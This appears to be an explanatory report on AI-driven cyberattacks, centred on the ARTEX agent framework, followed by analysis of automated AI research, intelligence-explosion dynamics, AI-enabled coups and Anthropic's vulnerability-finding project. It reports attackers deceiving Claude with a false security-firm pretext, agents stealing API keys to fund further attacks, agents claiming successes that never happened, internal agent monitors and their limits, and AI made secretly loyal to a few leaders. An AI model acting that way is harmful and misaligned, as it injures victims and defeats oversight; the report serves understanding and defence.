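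A Chinese security engineer, known online as Autumn-27, published ARTEX on GitHub in July. It was meant for penetration testing, in which an organisation lets someone attack its systems to find the weak points. The engineer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, and denies responsibility for the crimes. By then people had made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that credits the figure to researchers at Datadog. Other developers have built on the copies. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes a variant that attackers used to steal cloud credentials. Withdrawing the original therefore did little to stop ARTEX, as with TeamPCP's worm code in May.

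ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so each user connects it to an outside one. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which are capable and cheap and showed no guardrails when a request looked like penetration testing. At least one ARTEX attacker also used Claude, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was wrong when he said, a week after the FBI's finding, that AI attacks were all coming from Chinese models.

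The alert's two best-known numbers came from companies. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* reports that the FBI took the three-hour figure from Microsoft. The other number, more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, reportedly came from the security firm Censys. Censys had counted 1,465 in a report of 5 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* says that about 650 of those were in two blocks of identical hosting, leaving roughly 815 that looked like separate installations.

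Neither count shows how many attackers there are, because a legitimate tester may leave a control panel visible and a careful criminal will hide one. Only about a tenth of the machines Censys found also ran something else that Censys classes as a threat. The FBI gave no total for the organisations that attackers had breached.

### How many people it took

The attacks on South Korean banks are the best evidence that one person can do a lot with ARTEX. From late September to early October, an attacker stole personal information about some 67,000 people. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* names the targets as Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, and says the attacker combined ARTEX with agents running on Claude. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably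 an individual in China and not a confirmed state group. If this single firm's judgement is right, one person without a state's known support took customer data from three large banks.

iAfrica also reports that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attackers took about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. That comes to about 13 organisations and 1.2 million records per suspect. This would be strong evidence, but it needs confirmation from the police or the Korean press. iAfrica lists the case among the incidents in the FBI's alert, while Soha's account of the alert gives only two main cases, the Korean financial firms and a supplier called ConnectWise. Seven arrests also don't show that only seven people took part, and one person can account for many records.

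The other well-documented attackers are established groups. Microsoft tracks one as Storm-0940, and CrowdStrike tracks another as Vapor Panda. Each firm links its group to China and dates the group's activity back to 2021. Neither group's size is public. Freedom Bunker reports that Microsoft has also seen a group in Cambodia, Storm-3358, use ARTEX against banks for money.

One person can now do more, even in a large group. CrowdStrike found a control server that Vapor Panda had left partly open, with transcripts of a human operator instructing the agents in Chinese. Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, said a person could type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The real gain is smaller than that ratio of nearly 40 to 1, because agents waste many of their commands. Check Point, another security firm, found that agents running on ARTEX still fail and report successes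 that never happened.

It is less clear how much skill ARTEX replaces. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Meyers described Vapor Panda as a group that was sophisticated before it had AI. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence team called the same campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. An intrusion at a Greek government body supports Meyers's view. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the operator gave the agents login material from 2022 and from an email leak in 2024, neither of which a beginner with a new copy of ARTEX would have had.

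Money is a weaker barrier than it seemed after the Hugging Face incident. Check Point put the cost of large ARTEX campaigns at a few hundred dollars. That estimate fits CrowdStrike's finding that the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in a single Vapor Panda intrusion, which would cost $140 to $420 at an assumed price of 10 to 30 cents per million tokens. A small group, or even one person with a job, could afford that.

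### Attempts and successes

Vapor Panda is reported to have breached either about 140 organisations or at least nine. Both figures come from CrowdStrike, and The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains why they differ. The lower figure, from CrowdStrike's own report, *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), counts organisations where the company confirmed that the attackers were active after breaking in and had installed a hidden means of access. The higher figure comes from CrowdStrike's later statement to the news site CyberScoop that about 70% of more than 200 targets were either confirmed breaches or, with moderate confidence, showed evidence of one.

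Nine is therefore the firm minimum, and 140 is an estimate that mixes confirmed and probable cases. The true number is probably well above nine, since CrowdStrike could see only part of what happened inside the targets' networks. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) points out that, as of early November, neither CrowdStrike's report nor the first press coverage cited a government or victim confirming the findings. Some support came later, when the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority blamed a known Chinese group for an attack on the foreign ministry, according to Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*.

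ConnectWise sells software to the outside firms that run computer systems for smaller companies. In October, attackers used access stolen from its backup service to try to get into the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 customers. That number comes from Microsoft, which said that most of the attempts failed. Some summaries of the FBI's alert, including Infosecurity Magazine's, wrongly say that the attackers gained access to all of the accounts. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* correctly describes the figure as a count of attempts.

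The security firm Huntress had confirmed break-ins at 162 customers by the evening of 16 October. That is about 7% of the 2,250 customers Microsoft counted as targets, and it is a minimum because Huntress sees only the companies it monitors. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports that by 19 October Huntress had found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 customers, with more than 300 successes, or about 30%. If the same share held for all 2,250, the attackers got into nearly 700. That would be consistent with Microsoft's statement that most attempts failed.

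| Campaign | Who counted | Targets tried | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise customers | Microsoft | Over 2,250 | A minority, with no number given |
| ConnectWise customers, 16 October | Huntress | Not stated | At least 162 |
| ConnectWise customers, 19 October | Huntress | Almost 1,000 | Over 300 |
| Vapor Panda | CrowdStrike | Over 200 | 9 confirmed, about 140 including probable cases |

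The backup service had permission to read its customers' email and files, so anyone who signed in as the service could have read them too. For most of the 300, it is not publicly known whether the attackers read anything after signing in.

### Earlier intrusions by AI agents

ARTEX made widely available what a well-resourced group had built for itself a year earlier. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* says the attackers deceived Claude into thinking it was helping a legitimate security firm. People reportedly made only the strategic decisions, such as which targets to attack. The paper adds that some researchers doubt the campaign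 was as successful or autonomous as Anthropic reported.

Anthropic's *attack navigator* later argued that the software attackers build around a model will set the most dangerous of them apart, because it lets the model link the stages of an attack without help. ARTEX is software of that kind, and anyone could download it. The attackers of 2025 depended on Anthropic's model, and the company could close their accounts. But a user of ARTEX who loses access to one model can switch to another or run an open-weight model privately.

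Both the 2025 campaign and the ARTEX attacks mainly copied information. The JadePuffer extortion attack was more destructive. Microsoft's *Threat intelligence* links JadePuffer to agent-driven attacks by a group it calls Storm-3168, which took credentials and deleted victims' cloud resources.

David Kennedy, the founder of the security firm TrustedSec, has described an attack that took 14 minutes and that the victim noticed only after four and a half hours. Nobody has verified his account, but the speed is believable because researchers at the security firm Sysdig documented a faster attack from November 2025. Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* reports that the attacker, who apparently used a language model, went from first access to full control of a company's cloud account in under ten minutes. Credentials left in a public place had made the first access easy.

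Other cases took days. Sygnia, another security firm, described one that took 72 hours. Kaspersky found that the attackers in a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America broke in by hand, waited two weeks, and then installed an AI agent. After that, they needed three to four days to gain control of the main administrator accounts.

These times are hard to compare because they start and stop at different points.

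| Case | Time | Start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's case, 2025 | Under 10 minutes | From first access to full control |
| Kennedy's account, unverified | 14 minutes | The whole attack, as he describes it |
| Fastest ARTEX cases, 2026 | Under 3 hours | From choosing a target to privileged access |
| Kaspersky's case, 2026 | 3 to 4 days | From installing the agent to control of administrator accounts |

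They also measure how long it takes to break into one organisation, so none of them is a doubling time. In Kennedy's account, the response took about 19 times too long to help that victim, but the delay put others at risk only if the attackers used the victim to reach them.

### Many parallel intrusions

Most uses of ARTEX fit the description of separate attacks. If one of the Korean banks had disconnected its network early, Vapor Panda would still have reached the Greek government. ARTEX runs on the attackers' own servers and does not copy itself onto a victim's machine to attack from there. The groups that Microsoft and CrowdStrike describe seem to have worked independently, and each attacked a list of targets that people had chosen.

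Each campaign therefore had a central point where someone could have stopped it. CrowdStrike saw the Vapor Panda activity come from a single control server over 11 days, so shutting that server down would have interrupted the attacks on all 200 targets. Each victim would still have had to remove whatever the attackers had left behind. The campaign was still active at the end of October.

The number of attacks did grow fast. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. That is an increase of 2.8 times:

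- log₂ 2.8 is about 1.5 doublings.
- 30 days divided by 1.5 is about 20 days per doubling.

This growth probably came from more people picking up the tools and existing users attacking more targets, although it resembles the growth of a cascade. CrowdStrike may also have become better at recognising such attacks. Growth from adoption ends when every would-be attacker has a copy, however many machines are vulnerable. But no single shutdown can stop it, because each attacker has a separate copy.

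Parallel attacks can still overwhelm defenders if the same few specialists have to investigate them all. Two features of the ARTEX attacks did allow one theft to lead to the next.

### Access through a supplier

ConnectWise's customers had given its backup service broad access to their accounts so that it could copy their data, and a single stolen credential worked for every customer. More than 100,000 firms that manage other companies' computers use ConnectWise's platform, and each may have dozens or hundreds of clients, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). ConnectWise has not explained how the attackers got the credential.

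The main sweep that Huntress observed lasted 141 minutes, from 06:13 to 08:34 UTC on 15 October. The attackers' program went through customers in a fixed order, a few seconds apart. If it tried all 2,250 in that time, it spent about 3.8 seconds on each, which is consistent with that spacing. A simple script could work at that pace. AI may have mattered more in the preparation. *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (Computer Crime Research Center, 2026) reports that ARTEX automated much of the group's search for ways in.

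ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October and published a first notice the next day. It cut off the backup service's access at 05:00 UTC on 17 October, about 47 hours after the sweep began. The sweep took about a twentieth of that time. To spare half of the customers, ConnectWise would have had to cut off access within about 70 minutes of the sweep's start.

The shutdown stopped further sign-ins. Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* reports that ConnectWise disabled the identities of seven of its applications and saw no successful attacks afterwards in the systems it monitored. But customers could not restore lost data while the service was offline. ConnectWise began bringing it back in phases on 22 October.

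Cutting off the supplier did not undo what the attackers had changed at its customers. In one customer's account, they had created credentials, valid until 2028, for two other applications, one of which belonged to Huntress. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that Huntress found and removed the credential. Customers without a firm like Huntress had to search their own accounts, and anyone who missed such a credential risked a second break-in, as happened to Grafana Labs in May.

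Public accounts of the incident describe only one step, from the supplier to its customers. For a cascade, some of those customers would have to be suppliers too. Suppose, as an invented example, that one victim in 20 is a supplier with 100 customers of its own, and that the attackers get into 30% of them. The average victim then leads to

0.05 × 100 × 0.3 = 1.5

new victims, and the attack keeps growing. If the attackers get into only 10%, the average is 0.5 and the attack dies out after a few steps. Real supply chains are lumpier than this, so a great deal depends on whether an attacker happens to reach one of the few very large suppliers.

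The FBI considers further steps possible because, in its assessment, ARTEX can map which organisations trust one another and use a weak supplier to reach a more valuable network. But an attacker needs a different way in at each new supplier, which takes time. The sweep at ConnectWise was fast only because one credential worked everywhere. The attackers' choices may also have limited the damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* reports that Storm-0940 mainly aims to steal data, and attacking every customer of every customer would attract attention that a spy has reasons to avoid.

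Attackers also can't assume that a supplier connects them to the targets they want. Huntress saw another wave of attempts against 16 organisations in fields such as national security and critical minerals. The attempts failed, mostly because the targets did not use ConnectWise.

### Stolen AI accounts that pay for more theft

Amazon's security researchers found something closer to self-sustaining growth. Amazon runs a network of decoy computers that look like real services and record what attackers do to them. Between 3 October and 5 November, ARTEX agents sent requests to some of the decoys that imitated AI services. The requests contained the agents' working notes, which in effect gave Amazon a record of the attackers' operation.

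According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents searched for AI applications their owners had left exposed and took their API keys, which are codes that let a program use a paid AI account. The agents checked that each key worked and added it to a shared pool. The accounts linked to those keys then paid for the AI models that ran the next searches. Amazon thought, with moderate confidence, that several separate groups linked to China were responsible for the ARTEX campaigns it saw.

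The growth model fits this arrangement quite well. K is the number of new working keys that each stolen key pays for per day, and m is the share of keys that stop working each day because the owner cancels them or the money runs out. The pool grows only if K is greater than m, which means that each key must pay for more than one new key, on average, before it stops working.

Suppose a stolen key works for two days on average and leads to 1.5 new keys in that time. Then K is 0.75 a day and m is 0.5 a day, so the pool of working keys doubles every 0.69 / 0.25, or about 2.8 days. If owners noticed the theft after one day, each key would lead to only 0.75 new keys and the pool would shrink. These numbers are invented, because Amazon has not published a count of working keys over time.

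The public evidence allows a rough limit on how fast the operation grew. The agents' notes named hundreds of targets. If the operation began with one key and took a working key from each of, say, 400 targets, its number of keys doubled fewer than nine times in 33 days, or about once every four days. The real rate was probably lower, since not every target lost a key. It could have been higher if most of the activity never touched Amazon's decoys. Amazon said it could not verify the successes that agents claimed on systems outside its view, and agents on ARTEX are known to make up such claims.

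Amazon called the operation "self-sustaining", but an operation can sustain itself without growing. If each stolen key led to the theft of exactly one replacement on average, the thefts would continue at a steady pace. The supply of stolen keys may not have limited the attackers anyway. If a campaign costs only a few hundred dollars, stolen keys save the attackers some money and make them harder to trace, but the number of exposed applications limits how far they can go. People also told the agents which countries to search and in what order, and some instructions ruled out targets in mainland China and government domains.

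It is unclear whether the operation ended, or what ended it. Cybernews says Amazon disrupted it on 5 November. The Vanguard USA and IBTimes UK give that date only as the end of the records Amazon captured. Amazon notified customers it thought might be affected, which would have led some of them to cancel their keys.

The company providing an AI model can close a stolen account, but it can't stop attackers from running a model on stolen computers. Attackers who expect to lose their account keys could therefore use captured machines, as the Toronto worm was meant to do, or pay for access to a model.

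Owners have little time to correct a mistake before someone finds it. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports figures, presented by Amazon on 3 December, showing that half of the company's new AI decoys now receive their first attack within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years earlier. Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, doubling roughly every two months. On one decoy, an agent that Amazon thought was probably autonomous carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes, including five different attempts to copy out the fake data.

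## A small group with AI that speeds up its own development

The attackers who used ARTEX depended on AI models that other people had trained, but the danger could also come from the people who train the models. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation can help build a better one. Progress may then accelerate until the few people in charge have abilities that nobody else can match. This would take months or years, far longer than the spread of a worm.

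### From automated research to a seizure of power

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider an AI system that could do all the work of developing AI, from choosing research questions to running experiments and refining the next system. A company with such a system could run many copies at once. The copies would find ways to get more out of the same computer chips, so the company could run more copies, or cleverer ones, and the next improvement might come sooner. Eth and Davidson call the result a software intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that accelerates because AI improves AI software, without more chips.

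The idea has support inside the leading companies. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and others published the GovAI paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and the paper estimates that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Years of progress might then take months or less.

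*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people could turn such a lead into political power. Even dictators have always relied on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. If AI surpasses top human experts at planning, weapons development and cyberattacks, leaders might no longer need those soldiers and civil servants. They could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could make systems secretly loyal to themselves, which other institutions then adopt. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects are the most likely to try this, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

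The step from a lead in AI to control of a country is hard to assess, because a company far ahead in research doesn't command an army. The army would first have to buy the company's systems, and other people would have to approve those purchases. A head of state starts much closer to control, with lawful command of the armed forces and perhaps the power to demand a company's best models.

The "small group" here would be the leadership of an organisation with thousands of employees and enormous numbers of chips, unlike the lone attacker whom CrowdStrike suspects of stealing customer data from three South Korean banks. Few people are in that position, and most of them are publicly known.

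### When progress accelerates

Better AI software lets a company do more research, but the remaining improvements become harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on what researchers call r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. "Quality" here means roughly how much useful AI work the same chips can do.

Suppose r is 1.2. To double software quality once, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research, the workforce has doubled in the meantime, because the same chips now do twice as much. The time needed changes by a factor of 1.78 / 2, or 0.89. In general, each doubling takes

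2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Above r = 1 this factor is less than one and progress accelerates. At exactly 1, the doubling time stays the same. Below 1, progress slows, even though AI does all the work.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 8 months | About 8 years |
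| 1.0 | Equally long | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.5 months | 25 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 times as long | 1 month | 13 months |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement, and a modest difference in r determines whether it takes two years or, at a fairly ordinary pace, a decade.

When r is above 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, however many doublings there are. With r at 1.2 the total is

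4 / (1 − 0.89), or about 37 months.

Taken literally, the formula implies that software would become infinitely good after 37 months, which is impossible. A chip can do only so much useful work however good its software is, and r should fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. Well before month 37, the predicted doublings would also become shorter than the time it takes to train a new model or run a decisive experiment. The formula therefore describes only the early part of an acceleration, and nobody knows how long that part would last.

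Eth and Davidson concluded from past research on AI algorithms that r could well be above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden modeled how far an acceleration might go before software reached its limits. They guessed that it would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but that more than ten years' worth was unlikely (about 20%). The two papers aren't independent evidence, because both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Those estimates describe human researchers who had more chips to experiment with nearly every year, so they may not apply to AI researchers with a fixed number of chips.

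Acceleration would also make a small lead more valuable. Suppose two companies both follow the curve for r = 1.2, one three months behind the other. At first, the leader's software is about 1.7 times as good as its rival's. Two years later it is about 5 times as good, although the gap is still three months. An ordinary commercial lead might become decisive in this way. This example assumes that the rival can't copy the leader's ideas, hire its staff or steal its models, any of which would narrow the gap.

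### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no role, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's own work is risky.

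The index measures who does the work, not how fast the company progresses. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace when it published the index in September. It had also estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two in its August risk report.

METR published better evidence on 5 November, in an assessment of Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including results for unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace had increased by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

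People outside the company could not have seen all of this. An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three such models between July and October. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had predicted a smaller speed-up for this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

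Establishing that AI caused the acceleration is harder. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause it. Its best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If 80% of the extra pace comes from AI, without it the company would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

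There are good reasons to treat the 80% with caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy. METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

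AI progress has also sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began to improve about 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new method can speed up progress for a year or two before its gains run out. The latest speed-up would differ from that pattern if it kept growing as AI took over more of the research.

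#### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up its own development. The company meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

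Five days later Anthropic told US regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the filing, in which Anthropic says it based the decision on its general pace and the models it expects to build, not on how its current models had performed. The day before, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expects. It made the filing as part of its preparations to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position has reasons both to impress investors and to warn them of every conceivable risk. The filing therefore adds little to METR's evidence about the current pace, but it shows what Anthropic's managers expect.

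#### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

An AI company can double its rate of progress without being in an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep it up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation does not guarantee this, as the case of r = 0.8 shows. They concluded in September that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

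METR's findings don't overturn that conclusion. Anthropic was still using more computing power each year, so nobody has observed what would happen if it stopped adding chips and staff. The Indian Express also reports that human researchers remain in control and that most of the acceleration comes from researchers using AI as an assistant. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

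Opinions still differ widely. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) made the sceptical case in late September, before METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind partly because of METR's report, so his view isn't independent evidence.

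### The dispute over limits

Much of the disagreement is about what happens to everything that AI researchers can't speed up. A useful starting point is the gap between what Anthropic's employees feel and what the company achieves. In informal polls in October, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. But suppose the employees are right, and the company is nevertheless progressing only twice as fast. If a share s of the time needed for progress goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the rest stays the same, then

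1 / (1 − s + s/12) = 2

and s is about 0.55. The other 45% of the time would go on things that AI has not sped up, such as waiting for experiments. Even infinitely fast AI researchers would then raise the company's pace to only 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2 times the original. For a much larger speed-up, the 45% itself would have to shrink.

Chips are an obvious possible bottleneck. A million AI researchers with the same chips as before can think of far more experiments than they can run, and the researchers themselves need chips to run on. Eth and Davidson accept that many improvements require expensive experiments, but they argue that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training more efficient, so a company could keep fitting more of them onto the same chips. This argument is sound but incomplete, because some ideas work only in very large models, and a small experiment may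 not reveal which ones.

Training time is a separate problem. Training an advanced model from scratch takes months, and if that never changed, doublings could not keep shrinking to weeks. Eth and Davidson reply that the same gains in efficiency could shorten training runs step by step. Researchers can also improve an existing model instead of starting again. These workarounds make it unlikely that training time would stop an acceleration at the outset, but how fast the acceleration could eventually go is less clear.

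AI may also be unable to automate some tasks at all. It does best where a program can check the answer, so METR warns that its estimate may exaggerate the real improvement. Choosing which research direction deserves a year of work is much harder to check. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Pachocki, Clark and their colleagues also acknowledge this limit, along with limits on hardware and diminishing returns to research, and that any of the three could slow or prevent an explosion. But Claude's share of leading roles at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in half a year, so any list of tasks that AI can't do goes out of date quickly.

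METR looked for such obstacles inside Anthropic and saw no evidence that limits in algorithms, computing power or data would halt progress over the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence available, but it is far from conclusive. METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times as it received more information, and says it isn't confident in its assessment. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

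More chips would eventually relax these limits. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further feedback loops, one in which AI improves chip design and another in which it helps produce more chips. Both involve factories and suppliers, so they would probably be slower than the software feedback loop and more visible from outside.

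### Who could intervene, and when

A first doubling time of four months is more than a million times as long as Slammer's 8.5 seconds, and about 77 times as long as the Toronto worm's average doubling time. People can hold meetings, publish reports and even pass laws in four months. But this process is much harder to notice than a worm, and responses to it are slower.

Anthropic's pace increased in about October 2025, and METR's public report appeared about 13 months later. If r is 1.2, almost four doublings could happen in that time. Zinner reports that Anthropic admitted in its filings that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened. Accelerations are hard to notice in time largely because test scores reflect research that finished months earlier.

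A delay of the same length also allows more progress the later it comes. Suppose inspectors need one month to notice an acceleration and a government needs another six to act on it. On the curve for r = 1.2, software quality would double less than twice in those seven months if they came at the start, but about seven times if they came two years later. A response that works well early on could therefore fail completely later, even if officials acted just as quickly.

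Coworkers are best placed to notice early what such a group is doing. For now they can also act on it, because Anthropic still needs its researchers and would slow down if many of them refused to work. Their influence would shrink as AI took over their jobs. Davidson and colleagues fear an AI workforce loyal to a few leaders largely because it would remove this check.

People already see only a tiny part of what the agents do. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. A second system passed about 50 serious cases a week to human reviewers. Such monitors may catch an agent that misbehaves, but they offer little protection against leaders who control both the agents and the monitors.

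Outside evaluators could help with that. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to its own risk staff's, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. Such an arrangement might have shortened the 13 months considerably. But the evaluators are there at the company's invitation and have no power to stop anything.

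A company's managers could slow its AI development within days, but a rival might not do the same. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Anthropic's policy also includes stricter recommendations for the industry that the company says it can't commit to following alone. Competition has one benefit in this scenario, because any one company is less likely to gain a decisive lead when several are accelerating at the same time.

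States have the strongest means of intervening. A software intelligence explosion needs no new chips, so a government could not stop it by blocking chip deliveries, but officials can find and close the large data centres that house the existing chips. Pachocki, Clark and their colleagues want governments to prepare in advance. According to InfoCom, they propose placing inspectors inside the leading companies and requiring regular figures on how much research AI does and how fast it progresses. They also suggest limiting the pace of improvement and giving governments the power to halt dangerous experiments. Having inspectors and legal powers already in place might shorten the seven months in the example to a few weeks.

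These measures protect against a company's leaders better than against a head of state, who might control the inspectors and want the government to have the lead. Courts, legislatures and the armed forces would then have to resist, which they could do only while the government still depended on people to carry out its orders. Other countries might also act, but according to the September paper, even the prospect of one country gaining a decisive advantage could cause an international conflict.

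## How large the damage could be, and what limits it

AI models that speed up research can also search software for flaws. Since 2026 Anthropic has published counts of the flaws its models find, which give a rough idea of how much vulnerable software a future cascade could exploit.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. It also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects.

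The table covers only this open-source search. The May figures come from *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
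| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog still grew. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and issued about three patches. At that patching rate, they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 remaining reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

Most of the flagged flaws are probably real, but many are minor. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

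Patrick Garrity, the project's most persistent critic, works for VulnCheck, a company that helps customers decide which flaws to fix first. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, far fewer than the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats the lower figure, which comes from a public ledger that Anthropic updates in occasional batches. The ledger is probably out of date, since Garrity himself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. He is right that Anthropic should explain the mismatch.

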